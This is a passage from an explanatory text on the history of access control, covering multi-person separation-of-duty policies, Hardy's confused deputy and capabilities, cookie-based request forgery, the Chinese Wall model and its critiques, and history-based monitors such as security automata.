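Ferraiolo and colleagues deliberately kept the constraints simple. Researchers had proposed many that were more elaborate, but the team knew of no commercial product that implemented the advanced static versions.

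### Requiring k people for n permissions

Li and colleagues pointed out in 2007 that researchers often confused constraints on mutually exclusive roles with the separation-of-duty policy they were meant to enforce. The policy requires several people to complete a sensitive task. A constraint limits which roles one person may hold, and whether that enforces the policy depends on which rights each role contains.

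They wrote the policy as ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩, where 1 < k ≤ n. It requires at least k people to hold all n permissions between them. If H(u) is the set of rights that user u holds, then for any k − 1 users,

H(u₁) ∪ … ∪ H(uₖ₋₁) ⊉ {p₁, …, pₙ}.

When k = 2, this is the earlier formal definition with one forbidden set. When k is larger, it forbids a group of people from together holding a combination of rights, and testing one subject at a time can't detect a violation.

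The purchase needs two such policies:

- P₁ = ssod⟨{order, invoice, goods, pay}, 3⟩
- P₂ = ssod⟨{order, pay}, 2⟩

In Li and colleagues' example, members of the Engineering and Quality roles can order. Accounting handles invoices, Warehouse checks goods and Finance authorises payments. Three static constraints enforce both policies:

- c₁ = ({Warehouse, Accounting, Finance}, 2)
- c₂ = ({Engineering, Finance}, 2)
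- c₃ = ({Quality, Finance}, 2)

Under c₁, three different people must handle the goods, the invoice and the payment, which satisfies P₁. The other two constraints prevent anyone who can pay from ordering, which satisfies P₂.

### Role constraints that look right but fail

Suppose that only Engineering could order goods when the company wrote c₁ and c₂, and both policies held. Later, the quality inspectors needed to buy test equipment, so the administrator gave the Quality role permission to order. Dana, who belongs to both Quality and Finance, can now order goods and authorise payment for them, which breaks P₂.

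Nobody's role membership has changed and Dana violates neither c₁ nor c₂, so a check of the role constraints finds nothing wrong. A complete purchase still requires three people, but Dana can both start it and release the money.

Li and colleagues show how to find such failures with logic. Let E, Q, W, A and F mean that one person belongs to Engineering, Quality, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance. P₂ fails if all of these statements can be true together:

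- E or Q, so that the person can order.
- F, so that the person can pay.
- Not both E and F, because of c₂.
- At most one of W, A and F, because of c₁.

Making Q and F true and the others false satisfies all four, and this solution describes Dana. Adding c₃ prevents Q and F from both being true. Since F has to be true, E and Q must then both be false, so the person can't order. There is now no solution, which proves that the three constraints enforce P₂.

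### How hard the checks are

Finding values that make a list of such statements true is called the satisfiability problem. Programs for solving it work well on most practical cases, but no known algorithm is fast on every case. Li and colleagues proved that several questions about separation of duty are similarly hard (coNP-complete). A single counterexample shows that a policy fails, but proving that none exists may require ruling out an enormous number of possibilities.

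| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Do any k − 1 current users hold all n permissions together? | coNP-complete in general, but easy for small k |
| Does every user satisfy the role constraints? | Easy |
| Do the role constraints guarantee the policy for every possible assignment of users? | coNP-complete, even for exclusive pairs of roles and k = 2 |
| Could any set of role constraints guarantee the policy? | coNP-complete in general, but easy for small k |

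The first question is hard because it contains the set covering problem, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of sets can together include every item on a list. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. For k = 2, the bank can check the users one at a time. For k = 3, the simplest method checks about 800 million pairs, and for k = 4, about 10.7 trillion groups of three.

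The third result surprised the team, because researchers had recommended exclusive roles for years without asking how hard it was to verify that they worked. Role constraints are still useful, because the bank has to repeat the hard check only when a role's rights change, which happens much less often than people joining or leaving roles. When someone joins a role, the system can just count that person's roles. The hard check also depends on the number of roles, which is usually much smaller than the number of users.

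No role constraint can enforce the policy if too few roles contain all the necessary rights. For instance, if Finance can both order and pay, a person with only that role breaks P₂. The company has to split the role first.

Li and colleagues also found a way to generate constraints from a policy, so that nobody has to guess them and then verify them. The generated constraints are often stricter than the policy. Suppose only Engineering can order, so each of the four steps belongs to one role. Making any three of the four roles mutually exclusive is enough to enforce P₁, but every choice rules out some harmless arrangements. With c₁, Alice can't work in both Warehouse and Accounting, even if one colleague orders and another pays, and the purchase therefore still takes three people. Making Engineering, Warehouse and Finance mutually exclusive would let her combine Warehouse and Accounting,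 but would stop her from combining Engineering and Warehouse.

Adding more constraints can't prevent this. Li and colleagues proved that when k people are required to cover n roles, role constraints can match that requirement exactly only if k = 2 or k = n.

### What the rules assume about people

Separation of duty works only if the users involved are different people. Simon and Zurko noted that one person can have several identities in a computer system, so the system has to group identities by owner. Otherwise the same person could order from one account and pay from another. Sharing a password also lets one person do both.

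The people who divide a task also need separate interests. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommended giving the steps to people with different skills or divergent interests. Ahn and Sandhu added sets of conflicting users, such as members of the same family. A company might forbid one family member to approve an order that another prepared, even though they have different accounts.

Personal liability gives people a reason to check each other's work. Nash and Poland described the RGL250, a hand-held device for approving payment instructions sent between banks or branches. Clerks typed in the instructions without logging in, because the officers who approved the instructions were responsible for their accuracy. The officers had to log in, and the device recorded their names. Several thousand were in use and auditors accepted them, although the device failed to meet even the C1 class of the US government's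 computer security criteria.

Two people can still commit fraud together under separation of duty, which assumes that finding an accomplice is risky because the person approached may refuse or report the attempt. The RGL250 made collusion harder by dividing the officers into a Green and a Yellow team. Each day, managers activated one or two officers from each team, and every payment needed approval from both teams. Clark and Wilson had suggested choosing people at random. If each team has six officers and managers draw one from each at random, a particular dishonest pair on different teams will be on duty together one day in 36 on average.

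The 2001 standard limited the word "user" to human beings for simplicity, while noting that it could also cover machines and autonomous agents. Sandhu had already considered the case where programs make the decisions. He wanted three separate programs to prepare, approve and issue a payment, and a rule that no single programmer may modify all three, which moves the separation from the people who carry out the steps to those who write the programs. He rejected others' argument that a single program could do all three steps as long as its programmer didn't use it in production.

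### When there are too few people

A company with two employees can't satisfy P₁, which requires three people for every purchase. It can still satisfy P₂ if one employee orders the goods and the other authorises payment.

Larger organisations have the same problem during lunch breaks and holidays. Supervisors often stand in for absent clerks, which Sandhu considered normal as long as they don't approve their own work. But when a supervisor fills in a voucher, there may be no other supervisor available to approve it. Nash and Poland warned that if the rules stop necessary work, employees will get around them, for example by borrowing passwords. Borrowed passwords also make the system's record of who did what wrong.

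Their solution was to let another authorised person repeat the earlier step and take over responsibility for it, which frees the supervisor to approve the voucher. Sandhu also suggested cancelling the voucher and starting again, or replacing the name on the earlier step while leaving the data unchanged. Replacing the name is the fastest option, but it protects the company only if the new signatory checks the work.

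If a business can't separate the steps, it can use compensating controls. The owner might compare bank statements with deliveries every month, or an outside accountant might examine a sample of purchases. These reviews usually find fraud only after the money is gone. They also need records that the person under review can't alter.

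## The confused deputy and ambient authority, 1988

The Clark-Wilson model lets a bookkeeper change the ledger only through a certified program. Such a program has rights that its user lacks, and the user may be able to make it use those rights on the wrong file. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in October 1988, describes such an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

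### The overwritten billing file

The accident involved a Fortran compiler, a program that translates Fortran code into instructions a computer can run. It happened in five steps:

1. Tymshare installed the compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output.
2. The staff had the compiler collect statistics on which features of the language customers used. It wrote them to (SYSX)STAT, a name built into its code.
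3. To make this possible, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which allows a program to write to files in its own directory.
4. The same directory held the company's billing records, in (SYSX)BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open (SYSX)BILL for writing. Because of the licence, the operating system agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

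Hardy called the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed. The 1988 article dates the events to about eleven years earlier, which matches the date of about 1977 in a version from 1994. Some later accounts put them earlier.

Retellings also tend to simplify the story. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler's job includes updating the billing file. In Hardy's version, the compiler had no reason to touch that file and could do so only because its licence covered the whole directory.

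### Authority from two sources

The compiler ran with the customer's right to write files, and the licence added the right to write in SYSX. Its programmers intended it to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler could not indicate which authority it was using. Hardy called a program in this position a confused deputy.

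Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), use the term ambient authority for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a Unix program that asks to open a file gives the file's name but presents no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a formal definition. Let Priv(X) be the set of pairs (object, right) that X holds. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user U, a deputy D and a pair (*o*, *r*) such that:

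- (*o*, *r*) ∉ Priv(U)
- (*o*, *r*) ∈ Priv(D)
- U sends D a request
- D exercises (*o*, *r*) as a consequence.

The accident meets all four conditions, with BILL as the object and writing as the right, but so does normal use of the compiler. Customers may not write to the statistics file, STAT, but the compiler may, and it does so because a customer ran it. The definition therefore also needs a condition on who chose the object. Karp (2026), in the mailing-list discussion *Confused deputy*, describes a confused deputy as one that uses its permissions on a resource somebody else designated. That condition excludes STAT, which the compiler's programmers chose.

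### Why the patches failed

Hardy first considered changes to the compiler. It could refuse to write debugging output to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but that directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have legitimate access to the directory. If it refused only BILL, other sensitive files would remain exposed, and someone would have to change the compiler for each new one.

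The operating system's rules were no easier to fix. Each clause that let programs open more files made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke legitimate programs. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy left it as an exercise to show that access control lists don't solve the problem either. Suppose Tymshare cancels the licence and instead adds the compiler to the access list for STAT alone. This follows the principle of least privilege and protects the billing file. But a customer can still name STAT as the debugging file, and the compiler will then overwrite the statistics.

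Tymshare tried a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities before opening a file. If the compiler chose the customer's authority, a request to open BILL correctly failed. The method was hard to generalise because some programs needed more than two authorities and some authority had nothing to do with files. The changes also spread through the system.

### How a capability prevents the fault

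A capability both identifies an object and authorises its use. In Hardy's solution, the compiler permanently holds a capability for STAT, and each customer passes it another for the debugging file. The compiler uses these capabilities instead of file names, writing the statistics through the first and the debugging output through the second. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler, because nobody can forge a capability.

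The table compares the designs for a customer who has no right to write in SYSX.

| Design | Customer chooses own file | Customer chooses BILL | Customer chooses STAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the whole directory | Writes output | Overwrites billing records | Overwrites statistics |
| Access list entry for STAT only | Writes output | Refuses | Overwrites statistics |
| Choice between two authorities | Writes output | Refuses | Refuses |
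| Capabilities | Writes output | Customer has nothing to pass | Customer has nothing to pass |

The third design works only if the programmer remembers to select the right authority each time. With capabilities, the programmer selects the file and the authority to use it in one step.

Unix has something similar in file descriptors, the numbers a program uses to refer to open files. In the UT Austin slides, a separate launcher opens the debugging file and passes its descriptor to the compiler.

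Hardy later worked on KeyKOS, an operating system built on capabilities. Its designers had feared that capabilities would take up most of the storage, but their systems were usually smaller than equivalent ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced many other mechanisms.

### The difference from a forbidden combination

A rule against combinations would forbid the compiler from holding both the right to write in SYSX and the right to write customers' files, so an administrator would have to remove one. Hardy's solution leaves both rights in the compiler but separates their use, so Tymshare can keep both the statistics and the debugging output.

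Which right the administrator removes also matters. Removing the licence stops the compiler from damaging the billing file. Removing the customer's rights only stops it from writing to the customer's own directory. The customer can still damage the billing file by naming BILL, because the accident used only the licence. The dangerous pair is the licence and the practice of opening whatever file a customer names. It resembles the email agent's pair {*m*, *s*}, which combines text from strangers with the right to send messages in the user's name.

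A combination rule doesn't depend on the compiler's code. If the rule forbids the right pair of access rights, nobody has to check which authority each line of the program uses.

### Access lists against capabilities

In Lampson's access matrix, access lists and capabilities look like two ways of storing the same table. Miller and colleagues called this view the "Equivalence Myth" because it ignores how programs refer to objects and how rights change. An access list records who may use a file, but a program still needs a separate name to request it. Access lists usually identify whole user accounts because people have to maintain them, while capability systems can give every running copy of a program its own rights.

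*On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk, 2016) proves that access control and capabilities differ in a small formal programming language. Suppose a program may write to location A but not to location B, and it tries to store a reference to B in A. The access control system allows this because B itself stays unchanged, but the capability system stops the program because it may not hold a reference it isn't allowed to use.

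Critics also claimed that capabilities couldn't enforce the Bell-LaPadula rules. In Boebert's 1984 argument, Alice has no clearance and holds a capability to write to an unclassified block of memory. She stores a copy of the capability in that block. Bob, who has secret clearance, may read the block, so he obtains the capability and can then write secrets there. Miller and colleagues answered that most capability systems treat reading data and reading capabilities as separate operations. If Bob may read only data from the lower level, he can't obtain Alice's capability. They accepted that Boebert's attack works where a capability is a string of bits that programs can copy like any other data.

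Another objection was that capabilities can't be revoked. The owner of a file can delete someone from its access list, but can't take a capability back from a program that holds it. Miller and colleagues pointed to a method that Redell described in 1974. Instead of giving Bob a capability for the file, Alice gives him one for a small program that forwards his requests to the file. She keeps a second capability that turns the forwarding off. Once she uses it, Bob's capability and every copy he has passed on stop working. But Alice has to plan ahead, because this method can't withdraw a direct capability she has already given him.

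Miller and Shapiro argued in *Paradigm Regained* that the supposed proofs against capabilities came from analyses that considered only the arrangement of access rights. Such analyses leave out what an intermediate program, such as Alice's forwarder, does with its rights.

Jerry Leichter objected in 2015 that *Capability Myths Demolished* gave capabilities the benefit of extensions but did not consider similar extensions to access lists. Leichter's example was the operating system VMS, which combined a file's access list with others and could take the running program into account. Frantz (2015) replied, under the same title, that the paper used no extensions because systems of the 1970s already had such capabilities.

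Leichter's example shows that access lists need not be limited to user accounts. But it doesn't help in the Tymshare case, where the operating system already knew which program was running but not who had chosen the file. *ACLs Don't* (2009) generalizes this objection, arguing that access lists can't make correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them.

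### Cross-site request forgery

Similar faults have since appeared in other systems, including phone apps that misuse their permissions on behalf of other apps. On the web, one form is cross-site request forgery, which exploits cookies. A cookie is a piece of text that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise someone who has logged in. The browser attaches it to later requests to that site.

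Suppose a user logs in to a bank and then opens an attacker's page. The page contains a form that makes the browser send the bank a request to transfer money. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, even though the attacker has never seen it, and the bank accepts the request as the user's. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism*, the standard for cookies, Barth (2011) attributes the problem to ambient authority, because the browser adds the user's authorisation to a request whose address the attacker supplied.

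Barth suggested that websites consider treating web addresses as capabilities by putting a secret in each one, so that an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't write the address. Barth warned that this was not a complete solution. One difficulty is that people copy and forward web addresses, which would also pass on the access right.

Bingler's *Cookies* (2026), the successor to that standard, repeats the diagnosis and adds a partial defence called SameSite. The IESG (2025), the steering group of the internet's main standards organisation, has approved the document. A website can mark a cookie as "strict", which tells the browser to withhold it from requests that another site starts. This blocks the forged transfer but also affects harmless requests. For example, an employee who follows a link from webmail to a secret project page may get an error, because the browser withholds the cookie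 that proves the employee may see the page.

Bingler suggests two cookies, one for reading and a strict one for making changes. The link then works, but the employee has to log in again before changing anything. This separates two authorities that a single cookie had combined. Bingler still advises websites to use other defences, since an attacker may find a way to start the request from within the site.

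### What capabilities don't prevent

Rajani and colleagues also showed that capabilities stop only some confused deputy attacks. They consider a program safe if, for every location the attacker wants to change, either nothing the attacker does affects the final value or the attacker could have written that value there directly. Programmers can exempt steps in which the deputy is meant to let a user influence a protected location, as when a customer's bill depends on the program they submit.

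Capabilities prevent the Tymshare attack, in which the attacker chooses where the deputy writes. They don't help if the deputy properly holds a capability for a protected location and the attacker controls what it writes there. For example, a web server may copy a visitor's text into a database that the visitor can't change directly. The attacker may also influence the deputy's choices, as when the deputy writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a value the attacker sets.

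Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities prevent all such attacks if neither the initial memory nor the deputy's code, apart from exempted steps, contains a reference to anything the attacker wants to change but can't. They considered this restriction too strong for almost any practical program. Without an exemption, it would rule out Hardy's compiler if an attacker wanted to corrupt the statistics, because the compiler must hold a capability for STAT.

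Their alternative tracks which parties have influenced each value and refuses to write a value to a protected location if a less trusted party influenced it. A full version also tracks influence on the program's choices, as in Denning's implicit flows. It prevents all the attacks they define, apart from the exempted steps, but it takes more computing time and blocks some harmless programs. *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis* (2026) notes that the proof applies to their formal language.

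A deputy can also use the wrong capability. In the 2026 discussion, Karp asked whether anyone had proved that capability systems rule out confused deputies. William Leslie replied that a deputy can put its own capabilities in a table and let a client pick one. If the client picks by name, the deputy has separated naming from permission again. Mark Miller, one of the critics of the "myths", added that a deputy is safe if it refers to objects only through capabilities, but that many normal deputies can't do this.

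Hardy's solution therefore depends on how the compiler handles its capabilities. The compiler's code, which is set before any customer supplies input, always writes statistics through the first capability and debugging output through the second. If a customer's input could make the compiler swap the two, the compiler could overwrite STAT using only capabilities it properly holds. The same danger arises when the deputy is a language model.

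## The Chinese Wall policy and access that depends on history, 1989 to 2003

A financial analyst can cause trouble with two requests that are each acceptable alone, whereas the damage in the Tymshare compiler example took only one request. An analyst who advises an oil company may read its confidential plans, and a colleague may read the plans of its main competitor. But someone who has read both sets of plans has a conflict of interest and can't advise either company fairly. Financial firms keep such information apart with a rule called a Chinese Wall.

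In 1989 Brewer and Nash turned this rule into a mathematical model in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*. In Britain, the Stock Exchange's requirements for such walls had the authority of law, and a firm that enforced them had a defence against some criminal charges. Access in Brewer and Nash's model depends on what the analyst has already read, whereas access in the Bell-LaPadula model depends on labels.

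### Datasets and conflict-of-interest classes

The model arranges data in three layers. An object is a file about one company. All the objects about the same company form a company dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. In Brewer and Nash's example, Bank-A, Oil Company-A and Oil Company-B each have a dataset. Bank-A's dataset is in the class for banks, and the other two are in the class for petroleum companies.

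The system also keeps a matrix called N, with a row for each subject and a column for each object. It resembles Lampson's access matrix but records the past. The cell N(u, r) is true if subject u has ever accessed object r. Every cell starts as false, and a subject whose row is still empty may open any object. After that, the simple security rule applies. If object r belongs to dataset y(r) and class x(r), subject u may access it only if, for every object c that u has already accessed,

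x(c) ≠ x(r) or y(c) = y(r).

Suppose a new analyst opens a file on Oil Company-A. The analyst can then open Bank-A's files, because they belong to another class, but the system refuses access to Oil Company-B's. If the analyst had started with Oil Company-B, the system would refuse access to Oil Company-A's files instead. Each analyst can freely choose one company in each class, but cannot then open files on the others in that class.

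In the formal definition, F contains every pair of rights to read two datasets in the same class, and the monitor checks F against U, the rights the analyst has already used. The example has one forbidden pair, the rights to read the two oil companies' datasets, so an analyst can end up with 6 of the 8 possible sets of datasets.

Brewer and Nash proved two theorems about the rule. T1 states that once a subject has accessed an object, it can access only other objects in the same dataset or in different classes. T2 follows from T1 and states that a subject can have access to at most one dataset in each class.

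Under T3, if a class contains *m* datasets, a firm needs at least *m* analysts so that someone can access each dataset. The largest class therefore sets the minimum, but the firm may need more if analysts choose freely. Brewer and Nash describe a firm with five analysts, each of whom covers a different car maker. If all five also choose Oil Company-A, nobody can open Oil Company-B's files, even though there are only two oil companies.

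### The leak through the bank's files

The simple security rule doesn't prevent indirect leaks. Suppose User-A has access to Oil Company-A and Bank-A, while User-B has access to Oil Company-B and Bank-A. Both obey the rule. If User-A copies information from Oil Company-A into one of the bank's files, User-B can read it and will then know about both oil companies.

Brewer and Nash closed this gap with their own *-property, which lets a subject write to an object only if the simple security rule allows access and the subject can't read confidential data from any other company's dataset. User-A can read Oil Company-A's data, so User-A can't write to the bank's files.

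Theorem T4 states that confidential information then stays in its own dataset. To prove it, Brewer and Nash treat every pair of objects that one subject has accessed as a possible flow from the first to the second. The *-property removes every pair in which confidential data would pass from one company's dataset to another dataset. The remaining flows stay within a dataset or start from data that is safe to share, so no series of them can move confidential data out of its dataset.

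### Sanitised data

Analysts also need to compare a company with its industry, which the wall would normally prevent. Brewer and Nash therefore allowed sanitised data, which is disguised so that a reader can't tell which company it came from. They put all of it into one dataset, the only member of its own conflict-of-interest class. Since a conflict needs two datasets in the same class, every analyst can read the sanitised data without an exception to the rule.

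Sanitisation works only if there is enough data to hide each company. An average over two oil companies, for example, protects neither, because anyone who knows one company's figure can calculate the other's. Brewer and Nash assumed that adequate sanitisation was possible and reported that firms managed it in practice.

The *-property stops analysts from producing sanitised data themselves. A program that can read Oil Company-A's confidential files may not write to the sanitised dataset, which is a different dataset. The firm therefore needs a process exempt from the rules to disguise and release the data, much like a trusted subject in the Bell-LaPadula model.

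### Why the wall must follow the person

In many systems a subject is a running program, or a combination of a user and a program. Brewer and Nash warned that defining subjects this way would defeat the policy. If the system kept a row of N for each such combination, an analyst could open Oil Company-A's files in a spreadsheet and Oil Company-B's in a word processor.

| Row in N | Oil Company-A | Oil Company-B | Breaks the rule |
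|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst using the spreadsheet | accessed | not accessed | no |
| Analyst using the word processor | not accessed | accessed | no |
| Analyst, whatever the program | accessed | accessed | yes |

The analyst now knows both companies' secrets, but neither of the first two rows shows a conflict. The same could happen if an AI agent's record starts over each session and one person reads the results of two sessions.

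Brewer and Nash still wanted to control programs, because the Clark-Wilson model ties users to particular procedures. For example, a firm might let an analyst run a spreadsheet but not use it on every dataset the analyst can read. Brewer and Nash therefore allow access only if the Chinese Wall permits it for the user, the user may run the program, and the program may access that type of object. N records history by user only, so switching programs doesn't erase it.

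### Free choice or a mandatory limit

Brewer and Nash claimed that the Bell-LaPadula model can't represent their policy correctly. They considered a system with three classes, each with three companies. They gave each company's dataset its own category, numbered 1 to 9, and used category 0 for sanitised data. To comply with the policy, each subject's clearance has to combine category 0 with one category from each class. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such combinations, and the administrator assigns one to each subject at the start.

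The labels then enforce the wall, but the analysts no longer choose their clients. Reassigning analysts is also difficult. Suppose User-A has categories {0, 1, 2, 3} and a colleague who covers company 8 falls ill. Companies 2 and 8 are competitors, so User-A can take over only if User-A has never opened company 2's files. The clearance shows that User-A was allowed to open those files, but not whether User-A did.

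The administrator could instead give every analyst all ten categories, which restores free choice but lets an analyst read every competitor's files. Brewer and Nash concluded that Bell-LaPadula can express either the free choice or the mandatory limit, but not both.

### Sandhu's lattice

Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, disputed this conclusion and also criticised the write rule, Brewer and Nash's *-property. Under this rule, a subject that has read one company's dataset can write only to that dataset, so it can't post a public notice. A subject that has read two companies' datasets can't write anything, so an analyst who takes on a second client can no longer save any work.

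Sandhu attributed the problem to treating people and programs alike. A write rule can't stop a dishonest consultant from telephoning a newspaper, but it can stop a Trojan horse from copying one client's data into another client's files while an honest consultant works. Restricting each program is enough for this, so the consultant can write for both clients as long as no single program does.

His labels are lists with one entry for each conflict-of-interest class. If there are two banks and two oil companies, [1, 2] marks data from bank 1 and oil company 2. The symbol ⊥ means that the data includes nothing from that class, so [1, ⊥] marks data from bank 1 alone and [⊥, ⊥] marks public data. One label dominates another if it matches every entry of the other that isn't ⊥. In Denning's notation for combining labels,

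[1, ⊥] ⊕ [⊥, 2] = [1, 2], but [1, ⊥] ⊕ [2, ⊥] = SYSHIGH.

SYSHIGH is the top label for combinations that violate the Chinese Wall policy, and the system never assigns it to a subject. It completes the lattice together with the nine ordinary labels.

Each user's own label is a high-water mark. Jane starts at [⊥, ⊥]. When she reads about bank 1, her label rises to [1, ⊥], and reading about oil company 1 raises it to [1, 1]. Reading about bank 2 would raise it to SYSHIGH, so the system blocks it. This label replaces Jane's row in N.

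At each login, Jane picks a fixed label that her own label dominates. Her programs run at that label under the normal Bell-LaPadula rules. The table shows her four choices once her label has reached [1, 1].

| Label of the login | Public files | Bank 1's files | Oil company 1's files | Files combining both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [⊥, ⊥] | read and alter | append | append | append |
| [1, ⊥] | read | read and alter | nothing | append |
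| [⊥, 1] | read | nothing | read and alter | append |
| [1, 1] | read | read | read | read and alter |

Jane can work on both clients' files, which Brewer and Nash's write rule forbids. No login lets a program read the oil company's files and write to the bank's, so a Trojan horse can't copy data between them. Jane could still remember something from one login and type it in during another. Sandhu accepted this because he trusted consultants not to break the wall themselves.

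Sandhu (1992) conceded in a footnote to *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, another version of the paper, that the original Bell-LaPadula model can't express the policy. His solution needs the rising user label and the distinction between users and their logins. Brewer and Nash were right about the original model, but Sandhu showed that a lattice is enough if the system records what each user has read.

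Like separation of duty, Sandhu's version requires each person to have only one user identity, which he admitted many systems didn't ensure. New employees also need a suitable starting label, since they may have read a competitor's secrets in a previous job.

Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, also found the original write rule too strict, but relaxed it differently. In Kessler's model, conflicts change as subjects write, and the system adds walls to prevent indirect leaks. In the earlier example, the system could let User-A write to Bank-A's files and from then on treat those files as conflicting with Oil Company-B's. User-B, who has read about Oil Company-B, would then lose access to Bank-A's files.

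### Conflicts that don't form neat classes

Both Brewer and Nash's model and Sandhu's lattice put each company in exactly one conflict-of-interest class. Lin (1989) proposed a modified version, called the aggressive model, in *Chinese wall security policy*. Hermann (2011) explains in *The Limes Security Model for Information Flow Control* that Brewer and Nash had implicitly assumed that conflict of interest is an equivalence relation. Such a relation divides things into separate groups and must be transitive, so if A conflicts with B and B with C, then A conflicts with C.

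Real conflicts need not follow this pattern. *Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Gupta, 2009), a student project that Lin supervised, illustrates Lin's objection with the Cold War, in which the United States and Britain both opposed the Soviet Union but were allies of each other.

A similar problem arises if an energy group sells both oil and gas. It competes with an oil company and with a gas company, but these two don't compete with each other. If all three are in one class, an analyst can't advise both the oil company and the gas company, although this would be harmless. If the group shares a class only with the oil company, an analyst can advise both the group and the gas company, although they compete.

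Gupta goes further than Lin and describes conflict of interest as anti-transitive, which would mean that if A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, then A never conflicts with C. This is too strong, since three banks can all compete with one another. Lin's objection only requires that transitivity sometimes fails.

The abstract of *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, a later chapter, refers to a major flaw in Brewer and Nash's proof. The theorems do follow if each company belongs to one class, but real companies may not fit this assumption.

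Under the general rule on forbidden combinations, an administrator can list the conflicting pairs directly, here {group, oil} and {group, gas}, without defining separate classes, and test each new request against the analyst's history. This makes staffing harder to plan. The minimum number of analysts is the size of the largest class when classes are separate, but finding the minimum for an arbitrary list of pairs is the graph-colouring problem, for which no known algorithm is fast in every case.

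### Programs judged by what they have done

By the late 1990s, web browsers were downloading and running small programs from strangers' websites. Where a program came from or who had signed it typically determined whether the browser trusted or confined it. An untrusted program often couldn't open any local file, so a text editor from an unknown company wouldn't work. A trusted program might have access to everything.

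*History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary, 1998) also bases the decision on the program's behaviour. Its system for Java programs, Deeds, can let a program read local files or open network connections, whichever it does first, but not both. To enforce this, Deeds needs only two yes-or-no values, recording whether the program has opened a file and whether it has opened a connection, rather than a full log.

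Another of their policies works like a Chinese Wall between types of behaviour. It sorts programs into browsers, editors and command shells by what they do. A program that connects to a remote site counts as a browser and can no longer open other programs' files or start new processes. A program that starts a new process counts as a shell and loses access to the network and to local files.

Edjlali and colleagues also considered a hospital database with two tables. One lists medical procedures and their dates, and the other lists patients and the dates of their visits. Together they partly reveal which patient had which treatment, so the hospital might let each program read only one table. But a hostile website could supply two programs, have each read a different table, and combine the results on its own server. Their policy therefore also forbids any program to both read one of these tables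 and open a network connection, so that neither program can send its data out.

Deeds has to recognise a program when it runs again, or a malicious program could restart to clear its history. It therefore identifies each program by a digest computed from all its downloaded code. This requires the complete code before the program starts, so Deeds refuses programs that load further code while running. In tests on seven Java applications, the preparation added between 0.4 and 5.6 seconds to start-up time. Checking the rules added little overhead, only 4.3 percent even with ten separate checks on each attempt to open a file.

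### Security automata

Schneider described such rules mathematically in 2000. A security automaton consists of a set of states Q, a set of starting states Q₀, a set of possible program steps I, and a transition function

δ : (Q × I) → 2^Q.

The function gives the states the automaton can move to after each step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and checks each step before the program takes it. If the automaton has no state to move to, the monitor stops the program. The table shows the transitions for the earlier rule against sending after a file read.

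| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Program does something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read | move to "file read" | stay | stay |
| File read | stay | stop the program | stay |

If a program sends a message, reads a file, does a calculation and then tries to send another message, the monitor allows the first three steps and stops the program before the fourth.

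Deeds is stricter than Schneider's automaton because it also prevents a program from reading a file after opening a connection. This restriction is necessary because Deeds checks only the opening of the connection, which the program could keep open and use to send the file later. Schneider's automaton checks every message, so a message sent before the read does no harm.

Schneider showed that this type of monitor can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a rule that, if broken, is broken after a finite number of steps and stays broken whatever happens next. The Chinese Wall policy is a safety property, because an analyst who has read about two competitors can't undo the violation. The monitor can't enforce a rule that every analyst must eventually file a report, because an analyst who hasn't filed one may still do so.

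A Chinese Wall automaton has to record which company, if any, the analyst has chosen in each class. With one bank and two oil companies, this takes 2 × 3 = 6 states. With three classes of three companies each, it takes 4³ = 64. Schneider expected real security policies to need only a modest amount of memory.

Separate rules can run as separate automata, and the program may take its next step only if all of them accept it. Designers have to identify every action that counts as sending, including any hidden deep in the system. For example, a request for a web page can carry a secret in the address.

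*More Enforceable Security Policies*, by Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, studies automata that can suppress an action or insert new ones, as well as stop the program. Such a monitor could block the forbidden message and let the program continue.

### Rights that shrink as code runs

Schneider's automaton and Deeds both record what a program has done. In *Access Control based on Execution History* (2003), Abadi and Fournet instead proposed recording whose code had run. They wanted to correct a weakness in Java and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, which both run code from several sources inside one program.

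These systems used stack inspection to prevent confused deputies. The call stack lists the functions that have started but not yet finished. When a program requests a sensitive action, the system normally allows it only if every function on the stack has the necessary right. An untrusted applet therefore can't delete a file by asking a trusted library to do it, because the applet is still on the stack when the library makes the request.

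However, a function leaves the stack when it finishes. In Abadi and Fournet's example, a trusted program asks an untrusted plug-in for the name of a temporary file to delete, and the plug-in returns the name of the password file. When the program then tries to delete that file, the stack contains only trusted code, so stack inspection allows the deletion.

Abadi and Fournet gave each piece of code *c* a fixed set of rights, S(c), and each running program a set of current rights, R. Whenever a piece of code runs, the system updates R:

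R := R ∩ S(c).

The trusted program starts with the right to delete files. The plug-in lacks this right, so R loses it when the plug-in runs and doesn't regain it when the plug-in finishes. The later attempt to delete the password file therefore fails, without any change to the trusted program. The method works like Biba's low-water-mark policy, in which a subject that reads unreliable data loses integrity.

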